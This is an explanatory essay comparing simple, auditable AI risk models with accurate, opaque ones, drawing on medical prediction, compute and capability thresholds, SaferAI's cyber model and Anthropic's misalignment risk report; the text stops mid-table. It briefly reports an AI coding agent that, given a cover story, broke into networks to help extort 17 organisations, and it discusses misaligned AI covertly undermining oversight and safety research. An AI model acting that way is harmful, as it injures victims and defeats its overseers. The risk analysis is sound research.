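# Should Regulators Prefer Simple, Auditable AI Risk Models to Accurate, Opaque Ones?

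## What makes a risk model auditable, simple, accurate or opaque?

An AI risk model is a stated procedure for turning evidence about an AI system into an estimate or rating of the harm it may cause. Regulators and developers use these models when deciding whether to release a system. The models vary widely in how easily an outsider can check them.

A regulator who must rule on a new AI system might have two risk models to choose from. The first is a public checklist of ten yes-or-no questions, where each yes adds a point and six points mean "do not release yet". This model is simple because it has few inputs and a person can apply its rule by hand. The second is a vendor's software, which uses several hundred measurements and which nobody outside the company has seen. This model is opaque because outsiders cannot follow how it reaches its results. The vendor says it predicts harm better than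 the checklist does. The new system scores four points on the checklist, which is a pass, but the vendor's model rates it as high risk. Which result the regulator should trust depends on what "predicts better" means and on what kind of checking the checklist actually allows.

### Inputs, output and decision

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling in two parts. The modeller first sets out scenarios, which are chains of steps leading from a hazard (the source of danger) to a harm, and then estimates how likely and how severe each one is. For an AI system that can find software flaws, a chain might start with a criminal getting access to the system, continue with a successful break-in, and end with a hospital losing its records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sorts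 the evidence for such chains into experiments (such as benchmark tests), records of past incidents, and expert estimates.

A high score on a hacking test is therefore an input to a risk model, not its output. Touzet and colleagues stress this because most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at the test score. The score measures what a system can do, but not how often anyone would do it, to whom or at what cost. The model's output is a probability, such as a 3% chance of damage above some sum within a year, or a coarser rating such as "high".

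That output informs a deployment decision, meaning a decision to release, delay, restrict or attach conditions to an AI system, including its use inside the developer's own company. Touzet and colleagues sketch one arrangement in which developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it, and the regulator compares the result with a predefined limit on tolerable risk. Present practice is rougher and relies on compute thresholds (amounts of training computation that trigger legal requirements) and on developers' own risk reports.

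### Accuracy

Suppose the regulator could run both models on 200 earlier AI systems, 20 of which later caused serious harm. These counts are invented.

| | Checklist | Vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful systems flagged | 14 | 16 |
| Harmful systems cleared (misses) | 6 | 4 |
| Harmless systems flagged (false alarms) | 26 | 14 |
| Harmless systems cleared | 154 | 166 |

The vendor's model does better on both kinds of error. But the share of correct verdicts is a poor summary of performance. A regulator who approved all 200 systems would be correct on 180 of them, or 90%, which is higher than the checklist's 84%, yet would miss all 20 harmful systems.

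The counts also depend on the decision threshold, the line between flagging and clearing. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should be based on how bad each type of error is, not on a statistical formula. Their example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who choose the more extensive operation whenever that chance is 10% or more accept up to nine needless operations for each one that a patient needed. At 5% they accept up to 19. In general, a threshold of *p* means accepting up to (1 − *p*)/*p* false alarms per correct flag. A regulator who flags AI systems at 10% accepts the same ratio as the surgeons do at 10%. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on how bad it is to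 hold back a harmless product compared with releasing a harmful one, which better software cannot settle.

To compare models without fixing a threshold, statisticians look at discrimination, which is how well a model ranks cases that end in harm above those that do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the share of all possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless system in which the harmful one has the higher score. Here there are 20 × 180 = 3,600 pairs, so an AUC of 0.85 means that 3,060 of them are in the right order. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

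Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the systems that a model puts at 10%, about one in ten should turn out harmful. A model can rank cases well and still be completely miscalibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of the tumour model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change. Yet even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for the extensive operation. If the vendor's probabilities were also divided by 100, its model's AUC would stay the same, but with a 10% threshold the model would clear all 200 AI systems.

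Real models also go wrong in this way, though less crudely. EuroSCORE estimates the chance that a heart-surgery patient will die in hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE's performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. But over the same period, the average predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

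Such errors can reverse the choice between two models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of two cardiovascular risk models on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had a very slightly higher AUC than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, whereas QRISK2 was well calibrated. If doctors treated everyone above a 20% risk, they would treat 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using NICE Framingham, but only 110 using QRISK2. A vendor who advertises a higher AUC therefore gives a regulator only part of the information it needs, and perhaps the less important part if the decision depends on a probability.

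Performance figures also depend on the data used to test the model. External validation tests a model on data from a different place or time than the data used to build it, and is ideally done by people who did not build the model. Performance tends to fall in these tests. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that a model with many parameters and few recorded events will overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its own sample. It will then look excellent on that sample and much worse on new data. For 104 cardiovascular models that Van Calster and colleagues discuss, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the drop seems to come from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank by risk.

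### Four meanings of "auditable"

A model is auditable if someone independent of its maker can examine its inputs, method and results. People use the word for at least four properties, and a model can have some of them without the rest.

In the most modest sense, an auditable model is reproducible: it gives the same result when another person applies the same method to the same inputs. Even a simple checklist may not meet this standard. Doctors use the Wells score, a short public sum, to judge how likely it is that a patient has a blood clot in the lung. One item is whether a clot is more likely than any other diagnosis. In studies that Van Calster and colleagues cite, doctors' agreement on the score was 0.38 and 0.47 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. The doctors all use the same arithmetic, but they answer the items differently. A checklist for AI systems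 that included the question "Are the developer's safeguards adequate?" would have the same problem.

Inspection goes further by letting an outsider examine the weights, code or data behind the result. This access need not be public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading AI companies, calls for deep access to non-public information under secure conditions, arguing that companies rarely publish enough detail to support a conclusion.

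Having access to a model's numbers is different from understanding the model. An engineer can see every number in a neural network and still not know why it rated one scan as dangerous and another as harmless. With the checklist, anyone can see which questions produced the points.

Contestation is the ability of an affected party to challenge a result. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that scholars have confused this with understanding. A person told that her risk score was 0.73, and why, may understand the explanation and still be unable to verify the data, try other inputs or produce evidence against the score. Stewart proposes a right to submit altered inputs and see whether the outcome changes, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. He also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those with an outcome, challengers with at least some access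 to the evidence won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. These figures are consistent with his argument but don't prove that access wins cases, because the no-access group is small, a single researcher coded all the cases, and Stewart says the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court.

### Three sources of opacity

A model can be opaque because someone keeps it secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call this deliberate opacity. Its defenders usually cite trade secrets or the danger of gaming, which means changing a model or its inputs to get a better rating without reducing the risk. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these concerns are sometimes real, but say that people can also use them to hide bias or shoddy work. They add that disclosure can be partial, with a rule requiring different facts for different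 audiences.

Complexity is a separate problem from secrecy, and full disclosure does not remove it. One deep-learning model, trained on X-rays to predict hip fractures, had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients who were alike in age, weight and similar traits, and also in hospital details such as the make of scanner, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent performance seems to have come from these patient traits and hospital details, and rather little from the bone. This would have been very hard to detect from the network's weights, and it took a well-designed test to reveal it. Cofone and Strandburg still think that people make too much of technical inscrutability, because a developer can disclose a good deal about even the most complex model, including what data went into it.

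The remaining source of opacity is unrecorded judgement. If a panel of experts rates an AI system "moderate risk" and keeps no note of its reasons, an outsider cannot follow how it reached that rating, even though no formula is hidden or too complex to decode. AI risk models are especially prone to this problem because, according to Jackson and colleagues, modellers rely on experts to bridge the gap between what present tests measure and what a risk estimate requires. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates, can at least leave a record that others can examine.

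These sources of opacity are worth keeping apart because they need different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes this point from the researcher Jenna Burrell, whose own list had secrecy, the public's lack of technical skill, and the workings of machine learning at scale. A court order can open a secret model, but it can't explain a complex one, which needs testing. The remedy for unrecorded judgement has to come beforehand, because no order can recover reasons that nobody wrote down.

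### Simple but secret, complex but open

Simple models are often auditable, but a model can be simple without being auditable. If the developer of the ten-item checklist gave each question a different weight and kept the weights secret, the checklist would be as simple as before, but no outsider could audit it.

COMPAS, a commercial score that courts across the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, comes close to this. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote its documentation, which gives the score for violent offences as a weighted sum of five terms. Anyone with the weights could calculate that sum by hand, though only this last step is simple, because COMPAS as a whole uses 137 questionnaire variables. The company has not published the weights or how it turns questionnaire answers into three of the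 terms. Rudin and colleagues tried to rebuild the scores from records in Broward County, Florida, and found that they seem to fall with age along a bent line rather than the straight one the documentation describes, but only the company can confirm this.

Sybil, a neural network that estimates the risk of lung cancer from a single CT scan, is nearly the reverse. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* notes that it is unclear which image features Sybil picks up, but its makers released it openly. In *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, Li, Salehjahromi and colleagues (2025) ran the published networks unchanged on their own hospital's patients. They found an AUC of 0.666 for cancer within a year, whereas earlier work had reported values as high as 0.96. The probabilities were too low for low-risk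 nodules and too high for high-risk ones. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* reports a better one-year AUC of 0.89 among 6,127 people in a screening programme, which is much closer to the use Sybil's makers intended. Outsiders could therefore find out where Sybil works and where it does not, even though none of them could explain its answers.

Opacity is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared scores that warn of a hospital patient's decline on the same 362,926 hospital stays. The proprietary eCART had the highest AUC, 0.895. The Epic Deterioration Index, whose structure and parameters are not public according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, had an AUC of 0.808. This was lower than the 0.829 of NEWS, a public score that a nurse can work out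 without a computer, but higher than the 0.757 of MEWS, another public score.

Most of these cases come from medicine, and one from the courts, because hospitals record who died and courts record who came back, so researchers can compare each prediction with what happened. Jackson and colleagues note that an actuary can check a flood model against flood records, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models try to anticipate have not occurred. The 200 AI systems in the table above had to be invented because nobody has a list of real systems that shows which ones caused harm of that kind.

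## Which risk models inform decisions to deploy AI today?

The risk models now in use range from a single number, the amount of computation used in training, to a 186-page argument by the developer Anthropic that its AI systems pose a low risk of catastrophe. The tests that developers run before a release fall between these extremes, as do some newer attempts to turn test results into probabilities and sums of money.

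### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI system poses a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has used the same two figures since legislators amended it in 2026. The version they passed in 2025 combined 10²⁶ FLOP with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

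A developer can estimate the FLOP count before training begins. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A system with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Doubling the text raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The developer can check the estimate by counting chips. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second and are busy 40% of the time, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Few other facts about a system are available this early, because it can't be tested before it is built.

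A compute threshold is about as simple as a risk model can be, because anyone who knows a model's parameter count and the size of its training data can calculate its training compute by hand. But developers often don't disclose those figures, so outsiders have to estimate them even though the rule itself is public.

The bigger problem is that compute predicts harm poorly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a formula that multiplies the probability that an AI system has a dangerous capability, the probability that someone then misuses it, and the probability that the misuse does harm. Compute is related only to the first factor, and only loosely. Better training methods let developers get the same capability from less compute, so a system below the threshold this year may do what only systems above it could do before. Specialised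 systems may also be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that President Trump revoked in 2025, allowed for this by setting the general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations but using 10²³ for systems trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Compute has even less to do with misuse. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with little technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in one month. The criminal gave the agent a cover story, and it then searched for weak points, broke into networks and stole data. Some ransom demands reached $500,000. The damage depended on the attacker's intentions, the agent's access to tools and the victims' defences, none of which affects the FLOP count.

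The three laws use a compute threshold to decide which developers must assess and report risks. It would be a very poor way to decide whether to release a system, but the laws don't use it for that. A false alarm creates some paperwork, while a miss leaves a dangerous system outside these duties altogether, so a crude and fairly low threshold is defensible even if some developers find ways around it. The EU law also allows corrections in both directions. A developer can argue that its system poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a system below it after considering, for example, how many businesses use the system.

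### Capability thresholds

Most leading developers decide whether to release a system based on what it can do. They test it, and if the results reach a threshold they set in advance, they must add safeguards or hold the system back. Jackson and colleagues collected the thresholds for hacking that companies had published by January 2026. Four of these thresholds show how they differ between companies.

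| Developer | The system crosses the line if it... |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| Google | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Amazon | gives a moderately skilled attacker material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them |
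| Magic | cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold |

Only Magic's line contains a number, and someone still has to estimate what the attack would have cost without the system. The other three depend on words like "enough" and "material". As with the Wells score, two assessors can reach different answers from the same evidence. For instance, Anthropic's framework treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research as an early warning. Anthropic judged its systems had not reached that point by July 2026, whereas METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had.

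Meta started with outcomes instead. One of its thresholds describes an AI system that finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software before defenders can repair them. The flaws must be ones that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find. This is closer to a risk scenario because it includes the defenders, but it includes no estimate of how often such attacks would happen or how much damage they would do. Several companies had set no threshold for hacking. xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but set no limit.

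*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that this approach never measures risk. A developer who finds a dangerous capability and adds a safeguard cannot say how much risk the safeguard removed, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The approach also tends to treat capabilities one at a time. A system might fall below the threshold for writing convincing emails and the threshold for finding software flaws, yet be dangerous to a company that faces both at once.

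These are serious gaps, but capability tests do change decisions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards, which its framework calls AI Safety Level 3. The framework requires them for systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out as it had for earlier systems. Anthropic therefore tightened security against theft of the system's weights (the numbers in its network) and restricted answers that could help someone build such weapons.

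Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released system but not a company's private tests, so they may be able to read the published results of those tests without being able to check them.

### What the law requires beyond a threshold

Developers above the European line must evaluate their systems and assess and mitigate systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. It lists four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

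For each of these, a signatory must develop scenarios, model how they could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. This requires much more than a capability test, but the estimate may take almost any form, from a range of probabilities and a range of damages in euros to a single word such as "moderate". The Code requires methods that are at least "state of the art" for both modelling and estimation, but it doesn't specify which methods qualify. A company that runs thousands of simulations and a company that chooses a single word after a meeting could therefore both claim to have met the requirement, and a regulator would have little basis in the text for deciding which was wrong.

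A developer's risk estimate may not determine whether it releases a system. Signatories to the Code must define risk tiers in advance and explain which ones are acceptable, but they must define these tiers by capabilities and can choose whether to add risk estimates. A developer could carefully estimate the probability of harm, then release the system because it stayed below a capability threshold.

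SB 53 leaves more to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets and applies its thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new system, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. The amended RAISE Act imposes much the same duties. Neither law requires a numerical probability or prescribes a method. An official can use such a summary to check whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework is any good.

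### From test scores to expected damage

SaferAI, the nonprofit where Touzet and several of her co-authors work, tried to build what these rules leave out. Its cyber risk model, which Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, uses six steps to turn an AI system's benchmark scores into a distribution of yearly economic damage.

The modellers first chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. In one, groups in the middle of a five-level scale of attackers' resources use ransomware. In another, groups one level higher disrupt infrastructure. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list.

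The second step breaks each scenario into four risk factors: how many attackers there are, how many attacks each one attempts in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. To estimate the probability of success, the modellers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to list the successive stages that an attacker must get through, and gave each stage a probability.

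In the third step, they set a baseline, meaning the risk when attackers use little or no AI. They took the values from intelligence reports and past cases, and one expert checked the baseline for each scenario.

An invented example shows how the parts of a risk model combine. In it, 200 attackers each make five attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $100,000. An attempt must pass three stages, with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, so it has a 2% chance of success. The 1,000 attempts therefore lead to 20 successes and $2 million in damage. If AI raises the number of attackers to 300, the attempts per attacker to eight, the stage probabilities to 60%, 50% and 15%, and the damage per success to $120,000, the chance of success rises to 4.5%. That gives 108 successes and about $13 million in damage. No factor is more than 2.25 times as high as before, but the total damage is about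 6.5 times as high, so a test of any single capability would miss most of the increase.

The fourth step is to select the evidence about AI. SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which consist of hacking exercises and tasks with real software flaws. The fifth step is to connect the benchmarks to the risk factors by asking experts, in effect, how many attackers there would be, or how often they would get past a given stage, if AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts did this in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. They covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, SaferAI used language models in place of experts, and a single human expert checked all the resulting values for implausible ones.

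The last step is a simulation. Each estimate has a best guess and a range, so the computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, records the damage and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution showing how likely each level of damage is. In the companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues say that this should let modelers state, for example, that they are 90% confident annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a system scores above a certain level. A regulator could compare that with a legal limit, as aviation authorities do when they require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

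In the SaferAI model, total risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI systems available at the time of the study, and higher still with an AI that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. The increase came partly from more attackers and attempts and partly from more effective and more damaging attacks, in proportions that varied by scenario.

How much to trust this depends on the estimates, and the human experts disagreed a lot. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which must fall between 0 and 1. They also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, and the hardest tasks are the most informative about future AI systems. The simulated experts stayed close to the humans on probabilities, but on quantities they often gave significantly lower estimates of how much AI would help, and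 their total risk was lower. This gap widened as the tasks got harder, even though the simulated experts were more certain than the humans.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The comparison covers only one scenario, but if the same gap exists in the other eight, a human panel would have produced higher totals there. A regulator who relied on the simulated estimates would then be using lower figures, with narrower ranges, than the experts would have given. I think this is the main reason for caution about the results, more than any fault in the arithmetic.

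Parts of the model are easy to rerun, since the benchmarks are reproducible, the method is public, and anyone with the estimates can repeat the simulation. But a second panel of nine experts would give different estimates. Murray and colleagues see some value even in such disagreement, because experts who reject a published figure can point to the exact factor they dispute, which is hard to do with a verdict of "moderate". The model covers only economic damage from cyber attacks, and there is still little data on real harm to test it against. Although it is the most detailed public model of AI risk in this field, Murray and colleagues recommend against using its exact numbers to make decisions for now, which would include decisions to release an AI system.

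### Networks that learn from new evidence

SaferAI's model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table that gives the probability of each event for every combination of its causes. The model uses a fixed mapping from benchmark scores to damage, so a new score yields a new estimate. Jackson and colleagues also propose a Bayesian network, but theirs would take in many kinds of evidence, including benchmarks, testers' attempts to misuse the system, and reports of actual attacks. Analysts would keep updating it as more evidence comes in.

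The updating follows Bayes' rule. Suppose analysts start with a 20% probability that a new AI system makes phishing (fraud by deceptive messages) much more effective. They run a test that is positive 80% of the time if the system has this effect and 30% of the time if it does not. After a positive result, the probability is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 40%. If reports then show an increase in successful phishing, and such an increase is three times as likely when the effect is real, the probability rises to 67%.

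An outsider can challenge any of these numbers and see how the estimate changes. Someone who thinks the test gives false positives 60% of the time, rather than 30%, can enter that figure and find that the first result raises the probability only to 25%. Stewart recommends this kind of contestation, which a capability threshold does not allow.

Larger networks are harder to check. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and an event with ten causes needs 1,024. People may be able to inspect each number but not follow the whole network, and experts have to supply values where data are missing. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a case study of phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold, so a regulator could adopt their method, but it does not yet provide a model that anyone can cite for a decision.

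### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is closer to actual decisions. It covers threats from misaligned AI systems, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but has a formal risk model only for the first. In the report, a system is misaligned, roughly, if its workings lead it towards conduct that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

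The model divides the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts. The first is harm from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineered. The second is harm that arises naturally but through a route that Anthropic did not foresee. The third is harm that arises naturally through one of eight routes listed in the report, such as a system undermining safety research. Anthropic divides this third part into three terms, which cover known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (meaning that it would appear across a broad range of situations), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

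Each term is a product:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that remains unmitigated

Up to this point the structure resembles SaferAI's, but Anthropic fills it in with ratings expressed only in words. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out these ratings.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
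|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high | low | low |
| Unknown, pervasive | very low | no rating | somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | low, argued together with harm | low, argued together with probability | low |

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. Without definitions, nobody can multiply the ratings. If "low" means 1%, the product of two low probabilities is 1 in 10,000, but if it means 10%, the product is 1 in 100. Two readers could accept every rating in the table and still differ a hundredfold about the risk.

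Readers can check some of the logic behind verbal risk ratings without secret data. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and a sum of harms cannot be smaller than any of its parts. Mowshowitz points out that the total must then be at least low, whatever the other terms are. He therefore rejects the report's suggestion that its arguments would probably still support "very low".

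Other parts are harder to assess from outside. Much of the argument has the form "we have seen no sign of this problem, and we would probably have seen one, so the problem is unlikely". The strength of that reasoning depends on how likely Anthropic would be to notice the problem if it existed. For a problem with an initial probability of 10%, finding no sign lowers the probability to about 1% if Anthropic would notice the problem nine times out of ten, but only to about 5% if it would notice half the time.

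This step relies in many places on the report's first claim, that the systems are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight covertly. Anthropic acknowledges that many other claims would fail if this one were false. The ratings are therefore not independent, and several could be too low at once. Murray and colleagues raise the same concern about attempts to quantify safety arguments in general, because simple ways of combining the parts often wrongly assume that they are independent.

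The same question arises over the "very low" rating for unknown pervasive misalignment. Anthropic bases this rating on four arguments that each support a weaker conclusion, "unlikely" for two of them and "somewhat unlikely" for the other two. Several modest pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if they share an assumption, and the table of words gives no way to calculate how much weaker.

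Anthropic also adjusted the final rating outside the formula. It reasoned that the claims pointed to a very low risk from the eight routes, but chose "low" out of caution. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Raising the rating was sensible, and Mowshowitz was inclined to go further and say "medium". But to reach Anthropic's rating from the published claims, a reader would also have to share its judgement about how much caution to add.

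The report also covers Anthropic's decision about wider internal use of Model 2, a system it was already using inside the company and had no plan to release. A compute threshold or a public benchmark would hardly help with that decision. Before expanding its use, Anthropic reviewed the system and tried it in a limited setting with better controls. According to Mowshowitz, the review was much shorter than the full assessment, consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and had to rely largely on evidence from earlier versions of the system.

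## Do fixed formulas predict better than experts?

Anthropic's review of Model 2 consisted mostly of discussions, which served as an opaque risk model. A regulator who rejects every available formula must also rely on expert judgement of this kind. So it makes sense to compare formulas of any kind with experts before asking whether a formula should be simple or complex. Psychologists have studied this comparison for about a century, mostly using predictions about parolees, patients and students.

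### Meehl's question

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how best to turn a set of facts about a person into a prediction. People can think the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, or they can apply a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table, that always gives the same answer for the same facts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call these clinical and mechanical prediction. They argue that one cannot simply use both, as is commonly suggested, because the two can disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school must still either admit him or reject him.

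Meehl was asking how people should combine facts, and those facts can include expert opinions. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia in which psychiatrists rated patients on a 30-item scale. Some items were highly speculative, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and the weights also came from judgement. The scale predicted correctly for 81% of the 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff, predicting in conference, were correct for 45%. A regulator could copy this arrangement by asking specialists to rate each item on a checklist and adding up the ratings with a fixed rule.

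A fair test requires the expert and the formula to predict the same cases from the same information. A test that gives the expert more information is still useful if the expert fails to beat the formula, because the extra information cannot explain that result. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after reading their test scores, personality inventories and an eight-page personal record, and then interviewing them. An equation that used only an aptitude test and the high-school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Meehl found about 20 such comparisons for his 1954 book. After one was later corrected, the formula had at least matched the experts in all of them.

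### The count of 136 studies

Grove and four colleagues later searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that predicted health or human behaviour and reported the accuracy of both clinicians and a formula. They excluded studies in which the two made predictions about different people, or in which each had information the other lacked. In most of the 136 remaining studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. The formula never had more information than the clinicians.

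Some studies reported correlations and others reported the percentage of correct predictions. The team converted both to a common scale, subtracted the clinicians' accuracy from the formula's, and took the median difference within each study. They counted a difference of at least 0.1 on this scale as a win. That is roughly the gap between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57.

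Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies in which the formula predicted better, 8 in which the clinicians did, and 64 in which the two were about equal. In the team's full report, published in 2000, the counts are 63, 8 and 65. The eight studies that favored clinicians had no obvious feature in common, so they do not identify a field in which experts reliably do better. Clinicians' training and experience made little or no difference.

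Almost half of the studies were ties, so "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary. The true share of ties may be higher, because the team left out studies that reported "no significant difference" without giving figures. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Outsiders can also rerun a formula, which they can't do with a meeting, and this gives regulators another reason to prefer the formula in a tie.

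A later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), cited in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020), had similar results. It compared mental health practitioners with statistical methods, and in its strictest set of studies the statistical methods were 13% more accurate. For predicting violence and other crime, Ægisdóttir and colleagues called them "clearly superior".

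### How good do the weights have to be?

Most formulas give some facts more weight than others. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the exact weights matter surprisingly little. His best-known data concern 111 graduate students admitted to the University of Oregon's psychology department between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated them on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes asked how well three facts known at admission predicted these ratings: the student's score on a standard entrance test, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the student's college.

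The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dawes then used regression, which finds the weights that best fit past data. He fitted the weights on half of the students and tested them on others, which gave a correlation of 0.38. When he instead put the three facts on a common scale and added them up, the correlation was 0.48.

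The committee's figure is weak evidence by itself. Its rating scale had changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. With so few cases, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.24 to 0.56, a range that includes both formulas' results. He also had data only on people the committee admitted. Their ratings were presumably all fairly high, and a narrow range of ratings tends to lower a correlation.

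Dawes had four other studies to set beside this one, though. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for each method.

| What was predicted | Judges (average) | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
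| Illinois grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | no figure | 0.97 |

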